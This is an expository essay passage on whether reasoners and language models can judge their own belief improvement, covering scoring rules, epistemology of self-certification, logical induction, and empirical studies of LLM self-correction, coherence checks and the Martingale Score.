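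Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three quarters of the time, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. Their probabilities were too low overall, partly because of the design. Half of the hypotheses were true by construction, and a model that didn't know this could reasonably have started below 0.5. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

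Igoe and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on the starting point. They compared how much each result changed the odds a model gave to a hypothesis with how much the odds that the hypothesis was true really changed. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the real change to the model's change should be 1. Every model's ratio was below 1, so they all overreacted to evidence. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, the ratio was 0.13. When that model multiplies its odds by 10, the evidence typically justifies multiplying them by only about 1.35. Starting from a probability of 0.5, it would move to 0.91 when it should move to 0.57.

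The experimenters then trained versions of Qwen3 on the same kind of data, using proper scores as the reward. One version, which states its probability without reasoning first, had a ratio of 0.89 and was the only one whose margin of error included 1. Another had the best Brier score, 0.177, but its ratio was only 0.41. It also gave more weight to the results it saw first, although their order should make no difference. A model can therefore give the most accurate forecasts while responding to individual pieces of evidence in the wrong proportion.

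When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Since half the hypotheses were true in every subject, the calibration may have carried over only because the model had learned that proportion. The evidence was also presented as tidy summaries, so the test leaves out much of the work of reading a real paper. Overreaction made the models' updates less accurate than they could have been, but every model still became more confident in the right answer, on average, as it saw more results.

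## Can a reasoner tell from the inside that its beliefs have improved?

Suppose a reasoner changes its credence in a statement from 0.4 to 0.7 and wants to know whether the new credence is more accurate. It can calculate the expected Brier score of each credence (lower is better), but it must use one of the two credences as the probability in that calculation.

| Credence used in the calculation | Expected score of 0.4 | Expected score of 0.7 |
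|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (before the change) | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 (after the change) | 0.30 | 0.21 |

When a reasoner raises its credence in a claim from 0.4 to 0.7, it can use the new credence to calculate the expected squared error of each. This is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.30 for 0.4, so the reasoner concludes that the change was an improvement. It would have concluded that the same change was a mistake if it had used its old credence. The two expected errors differ by 0.09 in both cases, the square of the gap between the credences.

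The same thing happens with any two coherent belief states and any proper scoring rule. Philosophers call coherent credences immodest for this reason. James Joyce argued in 2009 that every legitimate measure of epistemic value must have this feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument assumes that for any coherent credences there is some evidence to which they are the only rational response. If a reasoner expected some alternative credences to be just as good as its own, it could rationally switch to them, so its own could never be the only rational response to the evidence. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

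A coherent reasoner's approval of its new credences is no evidence that they have improved, because immodesty means it will approve of them whether the change helped or harmed it. The calculation would look the same if a hypnotist had moved the credence from 0.4 to 0.7. Disapproval is more informative, because an incoherent reasoner can work out that other credences would score better in every possible case. Introspection can therefore reveal a fault, even though it can't confirm an improvement.

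### The problem of the criterion

Sextus Empiricus described a version of this difficulty in antiquity, and Roderick Chisholm revived it in the twentieth century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* puts it as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell which are true? It seems we need a good method to answer the first question, but can recognise one only if we already know some of the truths it should deliver.

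Chisholm saw three possible responses. Particularists start with particular truths and judge methods by whether they produce those truths. Methodists start with a method and accept whatever it produces. Sceptics conclude that neither question has an answer. Anyone who evaluates an artificial reasoner faces the same choice. Scoring the reasoner on questions with agreed answers is particularist, while requiring its credences to be coherent regardless of their content is methodist.

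According to Chisholm, all three responses beg the question, including scepticism, because the sceptic assumes that neither question can be answered first. Chisholm preferred particularism because he thought that a methodist's starting criterion would be broad and arbitrary, and that the empiricist criteria he examined would rule out much of what people ordinarily know. His positive case was little more than the remark that we do know many things, which particularists already assume. He accepted that the problem has no solution, and recommended particularism because it at least lets epistemologists make progress.

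### Certifying one's own reliability

A reasoner might hope to show that its beliefs are improving by pointing to its track record. William Alston argued that this always involves a kind of circularity when the beliefs come from a basic source, such as perception, memory or reasoning. To show that perception is reliable, someone would check many perceptual beliefs and count how many were true, but the checking would itself rely on perception. Thomas Reid had compared such attempts to asking a man whether he is honest. Alston called the argument epistemically circular, because nobody could defend its premises for long without assuming its conclusion. It is not circular in the ordinary sense, since "perception is reliable" is not one of its premises.

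The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* illustrates the problem with an example by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is always right. Vogel called this bootstrapping. A gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record, because Roxanne never checked the fuel level any other way. Someone who grades a language model against an answer key that the same model wrote makes a similar mistake.

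Stewart Cohen traced the problem to theories on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable, which makes its reliability too easy to know. The obvious remedy is to require the reasoner to know first that the source is reliable. This blocks Roxanne's reasoning, but it leads back to the problem of the criterion. To learn that a source is reliable, a reasoner must know that some of its results are true. It could check them with a second source, but it would first have to know that the second source was reliable too, and it would eventually run out of sources.

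### What the replies allow a reasoner to claim

Externalists hold that a belief can be justified by facts the believer is unaware of. Reliabilism, one externalist view, holds that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. Reliabilists can therefore accept that a track-record argument sometimes works. If perception is reliable, the argument's premises are justified, and so is its conclusion. Alston accepted this but thought it offered little, since a crystal-ball gazer can also say that if crystal balls are reliable, their track record shows that they are. An externalist reasoner may claim that its beliefs have improved if its way of revising them is reliable, but it cannot tell from the inside whether it is reliable. Vogel and Richard Fumerton took cases like Roxanne's as a reason to reject reliabilism.

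One defence of reliabilism is that circular arguments fail only as a way of persuading people. Anyone who doubts the gauge will also doubt Roxanne's premises. Likewise, a reasoner with reason to distrust a source cannot restore its trust by consulting that source. Both points are correct, but they do not explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, because she never doubted the gauge and was not trying to persuade anyone.

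Coherentists treat a reasoner's beliefs about its own reliability as part of the same system as its other beliefs, so the reasoner doesn't need to establish them first. It may claim that its views of the world and of itself support each other. James Van Cleve objected that this changes only the timing. Roxanne goes through the same steps, but according to coherentists she comes to know the premises and the conclusion together instead of one after the other. Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable source, from reflective knowledge, which also needs a coherent view of that source. His distinction faces the same objection.

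A third reply is reflective equilibrium. A reasoner starts with all its beliefs, including beliefs about which methods are good, and adjusts them until they give the best overall explanation. It may reject a method that gives absurd results, or reject a belief that conflicts with a well-tested method, so neither particular truths nor methods always come first. This is probably the best description of how careful reasoners proceed, but it supports only the claim that the reasoner's beliefs and standards fit together better than they did. Two reasoners with different starting points could each reach an equilibrium and still disagree.

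### Deferring to a later self

A reasoner can also look ahead and ask whether its later beliefs will be better than its present ones. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which he proposed in 1984, tells it to treat its later self as an expert. If C stands for its present credences, then

C(X given that my later credence in X will be r) = r.

This follows from conditionalization in ordinary cases. Suppose a reasoner will learn exactly one of several alternatives and plans to conditionalize on it. Its later credence in X will be r if it learns one of the alternatives given which its present credence in X is r. Its present credence in X given that one of those alternatives is true is therefore also r. In the earlier example of a test for H, a reasoner that found out only that its credence in H would be 0.8 tomorrow could infer that the result will be positive, and should move to 0.8 now.

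But later selves are not always better informed. David Christensen imagined someone who is about to take a drug that will make them confident that they can fly. Under the reflection principle, they should be confident now, given that they will be later. William Talbott pointed out that even forgetting is a problem for the principle. Suppose someone is almost certain that they had spaghetti for dinner tonight. In a year they will remember only that they have spaghetti about one evening in ten, so their credence will be 0.1. The principle would require them to lower it to 0.1 tonight, which would be absurd.

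Ray Briggs and others have therefore restricted the principle. A reasoner should defer completely if it is certain that its later self will have the same evidence plus some more, all of it true, and will have conditionalized on it. If it is less than certain, it should defer less. In a constructed case, a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in H is 90% confident that it will see a genuine test result, and thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will push its credence to 0.8 whatever the truth is. Given that its later credence will be 0.8, its present credence in H should be

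(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.41/0.55, or about 0.75.

With this restriction, the principle gives a reasoner a reason to expect improvement that does not come from immodesty. Before the test, the reasoner, judging from its credence of 0.5, approves of a plan to follow the result and rejects a plan to move to 0.8 regardless, because it knows how each change would come about. After the change, a reasoner that followed the evidence and one that was tampered with both have a credence of 0.8 and are satisfied with it. To tell which it is, a reasoner needs a trustworthy record of how it reached that credence. When developers retrain a language model on documents full of false claims, as Slocum and colleagues did, the model has no such record unless someone gives it one.

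### Improving beliefs by thinking

In the cases so far, the reasoner has learned something about the world between one belief state and the next. It can also improve its beliefs by thinking, but conditionalization doesn't cover this, because a coherent reasoner is already certain of every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A real reasoner might sensibly start with a credence of 0.1 in this claim and change it after doing the calculation.

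Garrabrant and colleagues use an imaginary market to describe good reasoning of this kind. As in the Dutch book argument, the reasoner's credences are its prices for bets. Here the bets are shares that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true. A separate process supplies a growing list of proved theorems. Traders are computer programs that see all the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. They must run reasonably fast, which means that a trader's running time on day n can be at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

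Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems proved so far and the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

If each day the reasoner priced a new statement and its denial at 0.6 each, like the incoherent weather program, a trader could sell both and gain 20 cents a day without risk. The reasoner can make this mistake a few times but not forever. Or suppose its credence that the nth digit of π is a 7 stays at 0.2 for every n. As far as anyone knows, about a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who sold shares in these claims, while limiting how many were unsettled at once, would gain about 10 cents per share. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner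 has to learn to assign a credence of about 0.1 to a digit being a 7 when it cannot yet calculate that digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Roughly, their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single trader, and each day finds prices at which that trader has no reason to trade. They also proved that any logical inductor's credences converge, and that in the limit they obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor learns to predict many patterns among theorems long before the proofs are found. It also comes to trust its future credences more than its current ones, which is a version of the reflection principle for reasoners that improve by thinking.

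These guarantees concern the long run and give almost no information about any particular day. Changing a logical inductor's credences on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, however foolish the changes are. A reasoner therefore can't use the criterion to determine whether today's beliefs are better than yesterday's. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and acknowledge that it converges slowly, wastes computation and does not select which questions to work on.

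The guarantees also depend on the list of theorems, which Garrabrant and colleagues compare to a database of machine-checked proofs submitted by mathematicians. The reasoner learns by checking its guesses against this list, so if the list contained a false but consistent claim, its credences would come to agree with that claim. A reasoner could search for proofs itself, but it would then have to trust its own proof checker. So even the best theory of improvement by thought relies on a check that the reasoner's guesses cannot influence.

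### Can language models correct their own answers?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a practical version of this question by asking language models to answer problems, criticise their answers and then answer again, without any outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, partly because the request for criticism seemed to push it towards other plausible options.

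Earlier studies had reported large gains, but some had used the right answers to decide when a model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. This method kept the model from changing answers that were already correct, which it could not avoid on its own. Another apparent gain disappeared when they wrote clearer instructions for the first attempt. They also found that extra computation often helps more when a model simply answers again. A version of GPT-3.5 got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right when three copies debated their answers over two rounds, but 88.2% when it answered nine times independently and the most common answer was chosen.

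Whether a review helps depends on how many answers it fixes and how many it spoils. If a model gets a share *a* of its first answers right, fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *b* of the right ones, its accuracy improves only if

(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *b*.

At an initial accuracy of 50%, *f* must exceed *b*. At 90%, *f* must be more than nine times *b*, so a model that is usually right must change very few of its correct answers.

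Newer models do better, especially when the question itself provides a way to check the answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task. In one, the model had to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula was true, which is hard to do but easy to check. The other tasks in the table are multiple-choice reasoning problems and expert-level questions. All figures are percentages of the questions asked.

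| Model and task | Right at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning problems | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

On the logical formulas, review removed about two thirds of the errors on average across the five models, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On the expert questions, the models changed many answers but improved much less. In a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing with answering several times and voting, so some of the gains may come only from the extra computation. But the models rarely made a right answer wrong on the formulas, which suggests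 that they were checking their answers.

Reasoning models review their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of them did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Training other models on examples with more reflection made them more accurate, but almost entirely by improving their first answers.

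Reasoning models do much of their self-correction before they reach a first answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of individual steps per problem, compared with 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one. Models seem to catch mistakes while they are working, but mostly endorse an answer once they have one.

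### Detecting an error and repairing it

To correct itself, a model might have to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and then fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately on three older models that had given wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% but corrected 29%, presumably because solving a problem again can fix a mistake that the model never noticed. Both models corrected fewer answers when they were pointed to the step they had identified as the mistake.

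Li also argues that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to repair. But the strongest model made only 30 errors and repaired five of them, so chance could explain the difference in repair rates. A useful check must also accept right answers, but Li tested detection only on wrong ones, so a model could have scored 100% by rejecting everything.

Models may also fail to correct mistakes they can recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning corrected the error 64.5% less often, on average, when it was in their own answer. At that rate, a model that corrected 60% of the errors in a user's message would correct about 21% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. Tsui traced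 the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting their own mistake.

However, planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. So for most real mistakes, a model may not know the right answer, in which case encouraging it to look again would not help.

A model can favour its own mistakes even when they are not labelled as its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without saying which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's, after allowing for how lenient the judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

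A constructed example shows how much this weakens a model's approval as evidence. Suppose that 70% of the answers a model judges are right, and that it accepts 95% of right answers and half of the wrong answers written by others. When it accepts someone else's answer, the probability that the answer is right rises from 0.70 to 0.82. If the odds of accepting a wrong answer are 2.3 times higher when the answer is its own, acceptance raises the probability only to 0.76. If they are 8.5 times higher, the probability reaches just 0.71. The model is then almost as immodest as the reasoner with a credence of 0.7, and its approval is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Such approval could also mislead developers who use a model's agreement with itself as a training signal.

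The most likely reason models miss their own mistakes is that whatever caused a mistake also makes it look right to them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more the solutions a model checks resemble its own, the more often it accepts wrong ones. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on very hard mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

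Progress in reasoning may make the remaining errors harder to see. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), judges find it harder to detect the errors of more capable models, partly because weaker models contradict themselves more often. A reasoner can find contradictions by examining its own beliefs, but as models learn to avoid them, more of their mistakes will be consistent with everything else they say.

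Models do much better when they can test their work against something outside themselves. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer, so they can run what they have written and see the result. The agents checked their work almost every time, and when a check indicated an error, the error was real 93% of the time. On average, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between the first complete attempt and the final one. But many wrong solutions passed the checks, because the agents themselves decided what to test and how to interpret the results.

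## Can improvement be measured without the right answers?

The right answers to many questions are unavailable. Nobody can score a forecast about 2036 for another ten years, and experts may never agree on whether a journal should have accepted a particular paper. Researchers have therefore developed label-free measures, which are ways to assess a reasoner's beliefs without right answers. A reasoner's approval of its own beliefs is weak evidence that they are good. An outside observer can get better evidence by asking a language model related questions in separate conversations, where it cannot adjust one answer to fit another, and comparing the answers. The observer can also record how the model's beliefs change over many questions and look for patterns that good reasoning would not produce.

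### Turning incoherence into a number

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat a model's stated probabilities as prices for bets and calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of statement i, vᵢ its truth value (1 or 0) and bᵢ the number of dollar bets the bettor buys on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. The profit is

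Σ bᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ).

The bettor may buy and sell one bet in total, split among the statements in any way, and chooses the split that maximizes profit in the worst case. By the Dutch book theorem, this worst-case profit, called the arbitrage profit, is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjoining range and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the combined range is overpriced by 0.0334. A bettor buys a third of a bet on each separate range for 0.2611 dollars in total and sells a third of a bet on the combined range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel, leaving a profit of about 0.0111 dollars whatever the stock does. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by the same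 amount would be just enough to make them coherent. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit always equals the smallest adjustment of this kind.

A simpler test, such as checking that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1, would have missed this conflict. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the arbitrage calculation catches every conflict of this kind. If the profit is zero, no further test of the same answers can show that they break the laws of probability.

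The method cannot show which of several coherent forecasts is right. Suppose the return must fall in one of four ranges, and four forecasters are each certain of a different one. All four are coherent, so each has an arbitrage profit of zero, but three of them are wrong. There are 14 ways to combine the ranges into statements that are neither certain nor impossible. Over those statements, the forecaster who is right has a Brier score of 0, and the others each have 8/14, or 0.57.

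### Coherence and accuracy across 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar tested whether coherence is associated with accuracy in practice. They picked 50 trading days in the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day, making 100 cases. They gave models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked for a probability for each of the 14 statements about its next return. They asked each question in a separate session.

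The 15 models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. Average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Yet the two measures ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Arbitrage profit, the label-free measure, showed a reliable difference in 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, while the Brier score did so in only 32.

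The Brier scores are close together partly because daily returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the curve would score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The accuracy scores therefore probably reflect how well each model handled the basic odds more than any insight into particular stocks. The correlation might be weaker on questions where knowledge helps more.

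Some models' training data may also have covered the test period, which Andrews and Sarkar note could distort the accuracy scores. This overlap could also inflate the correlation, because a model that had memorised the returns would be both accurate and coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was released before the test period, so its scores do not have this problem.

### The same model, asked differently

Andrews and Sarkar ran their other experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, and found that its coherence depended heavily on how they asked the questions. When they put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero. When they kept the questions separate but added an irrelevant remark from the user, it rose as much as tenfold. In one of the two most harmful remarks, the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. In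 the other, the user said only that they felt optimistic. A comment that the user had drunk coffee that morning also made a measurable difference.

The gut feeling probably had its effect by pulling every answer towards the same number. Suppose a model would otherwise give a statement 0.3 and its denial 0.7. If it moves both answers halfway to 0.7, the results are 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Random variation was not the main cause of the model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were the same on all five runs.

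Useful information could also raise the arbitrage profit. The profit rose when the prompt named the company, and rose further when the prompt included a news headline about the company. A model that becomes less coherent after learning something relevant has not necessarily become less accurate, because the new information may have improved most of its individual answers while making them less consistent with each other.

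Arbitrage profit also depends on the choice of questions. Adding statements to a set can never lower its profit. Even when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed, the profit was higher for sets in which more of the probabilities had to add up. To compare a model before and after a revision, an experimenter should therefore use the same statements, wording and number of questions per session both times.

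With those precautions, the measure can assess forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known, which accuracy scores cannot do. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of the stocks' returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.0070 and 0.0080, several times higher than for the next day.

### Which checks go with accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier split coherence into ten checks and compared forecasters' results on each with their accuracy. They built the forecasters from eight models that newer ones have since overtaken, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The forecasters answered questions about real events, such as elections. Prediction websites supplied 242 of the questions, and a model generated another 1,000 from news articles. The events happened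 after the models' training data ended, but their outcomes were already known, so Paleka and colleagues could score the answers.

They also measured incoherence by a guaranteed profit, but with a logarithmic rule that is stricter near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a statement and its denial add up to 1.1 and give a violation of 0.010. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is just as far from 1, but they give a violation of 0.057 because 0.01 is much more extreme than 0.11, the credence that would be coherent with 0.89.

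In the table, C stands for the forecaster's credence. A positive correlation means that forecasters who did worse on the check also had worse Brier scores. The last column shows whether a forecaster could pass by answering 0.5 to everything.

| Check | Requirement | Website questions | News questions | Does 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | C(P) + C(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | C(P) is the same however P is worded | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
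| Consequence | If P implies Q, C(P) ≤ C(Q) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And/or | C(P) + C(Q) = C(P or Q) + C(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | C(P and Q) is within the limits set by C(P) and C(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | C(P or Q) is within the limits set by C(P) and C(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| But | C(P or Q) = C(P) + C(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | C(P) × C(Q given P) = C(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
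| Double conditional | The same rule for three statements | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | C(P) is the weighted average of C(P given Q) and C(P given not Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. Negation, the most familiar check, predicted accuracy fairly well on one set, but on the other, better results on the check went with lower accuracy.

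A forecaster that always says 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks without knowing anything. It fails the conditional check, for example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The three checks it fails had the strongest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, and two of them were among the top three on the website questions. This suggests that a check is more informative when a forecaster can't pass it by being vague and needs some idea of how events are related.

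Averaged over all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues found slightly lower correlations, 0.55 and 0.38, when they used the models' error rates on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge with an answer key. But they tested only a small range of forecasters, and they acknowledge that the correlation arises partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

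### Why a good indicator can be a poor target

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, a developer might try to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. One version of their adjusted forecaster asks the model about a question and its denial, then finds the consistent pair of answers that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the original pair. It reports the new answer to the original question. They repeated the adjustment up to four times, and built other versions around the paraphrase and expected evidence checks. The table gives the results on the news questions after four rounds. Lower is better in every column.

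| Adjusted for | Violation of that check, before and after | Average violation of all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 to 0.003 and 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version improved on the checks it targeted. But adjusting for negation more than doubled the violations of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the gains did not reliably carry over to other checks or to accuracy. The expected evidence version worked best, perhaps because it brought in related events that the model would otherwise have left out.

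The loss of accuracy is consistent with the theorem that some coherent belief state always scores better than an incoherent one, because the theorem concerns the total score for all the statements together. Suppose a forecaster gives a statement 0.8 and its denial 0.4, and repairs these to 0.7 and 0.3. If the statement is true, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.20 to 0.18, as the theorem guarantees. But the error on the original statement rises from 0.04 to 0.09, so someone who asked only about that statement now has a worse answer. If a model handles negated questions less well than plain ones, mixing the two answers could easily do more harm than good.

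Accuracy and coherence are correlated across models because a model with a better picture of the world tends to give more accurate answers, and accurate answers fit together better, as the events they describe do. Making a model's probabilities for a statement and its denial add up to 1 does not improve that picture. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, although it had learned nothing more about the stocks. Improving accuracy seems to improve coherence more dependably than the reverse. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of real forecasts in 2025, its answers became more consistent even though the training did not aim at consistency.

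An evaluator should therefore ask how a model became more coherent before taking this as a sign of improvement. It also helps to hold back some checks that nobody tries to improve the model on. The average over all ten checks ranked the five versions of GPT-4o mini almost as their Brier scores did, and clearly showed that the negation version had got worse. Five versions of one model are weak evidence, but the result makes sense, since nobody had tried to improve the model on most of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest a similar approach for training, in which an adversary keeps generating new checks that the model is expected to fail.

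### The Martingale Score

Consistency checks compare answers given at one time. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look instead at how beliefs change. A reasoner that plans to conditionalize cannot expect to move in a particular direction, so nobody should be able to predict its changes of mind from its prior alone. He and colleagues record a belief before a step of reasoning, b, and the change that follows, Δ. They do this for many questions and fit the straight line Δ = β₀ + β₁b. The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of that line:

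M = Cov(Δ, b) / Var(b).

Var(b) measures how widely the priors are spread, and Cov(Δ, b) is the average of Δ × b minus the product of the averages of Δ and b. If the average change is zero at every value of b, the averages of Δ and Δ × b are both zero, so the covariance and M are also zero.

In a constructed example, a reasoner starts with credences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in four statements and ends with 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. Its high credences rise and its low ones fall, and M is 0.07/0.20 = 0.35. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment and liken it to confirmation bias, people's habit of favouring evidence for what they already think. A negative M means credences tend to move towards the middle.

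The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4. The models answered forecasting questions, assessed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and used abstracts and reviews to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept papers. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It did so with no special instructions, instructions to be critical of its own opinion, or instructions to argue only for its existing belief.

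With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. These figures are for a single step and can compound. At 0.04 per step, a gap of 0.10 between two credences would grow to about 0.15 after ten steps. Debate did better on forecasting, where none of its 18 scores differed reliably from zero.

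Telling a model to argue only for its existing belief should raise its score, which makes the instruction a useful test of the measure. The instruction raised scores for five of the six models on forecasting questions. But on paper reviews, three of the six had negative scores under this instruction, so the measure did not detect the entrenchment that the experimenters had asked for.

One reason may be how He and colleagues measured beliefs. They took the probabilities from GPT-4o rather than from the models that did the reasoning. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning as an outside observer and gave its own probability before the first step and after each later one. Two human raters agreed with it fairly well (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), though on 20 problems at most. The scores therefore measure how the reasoning would change a reader's beliefs, which may differ from how it changed those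 of the model that wrote it.

### Does a better Martingale Score mean better beliefs?

He et al. found that, on forecasting questions, combinations of model, prompt and method with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions, as measured by Brier score. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what always answering 0.5 would get, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse than 0.25.

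They could not show the same link for paper reviews, as they admit in their discussion of limitations, although in one caption they claim a positive correlation across all the experiments. They attribute the missing link to noise in acceptance decisions, which is plausible, since two committees judging the same papers often disagree. Even so, the evidence for the link comes from one type of question, on which the models did little better than chance. They also describe the link as causal, but a comparison across models and prompts cannot establish causation.

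A reasoner can also score well on this formula without improving. One that never changes its mind has Δ = 0 for every question, so it gets a perfect score of 0. The four forecasters who were certain of different ranges would each get that score, including the three who were wrong. A reasoner that raised or lowered each of its credences by 0.2 at random would also score about 0, although this would increase its expected squared error by 0.04.

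A reasoner can also get a bad score while its beliefs improve. Suppose it first assigns a probability of 0.6 to half the statements, of which 80% are true, and 0.4 to the rest, of which 20% are true. After thinking, it moves these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. Its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16 and it is now perfectly calibrated, but M is 2, far higher than any score in the study. The reasoner's fault is that its first impressions were underconfident, since it could have foreseen that it would grow more confident. M can't be used to distinguish this fault from biased thinking afterwards. Something similar may have happened in the study, where reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average even though most of the scores indicated entrenchment.

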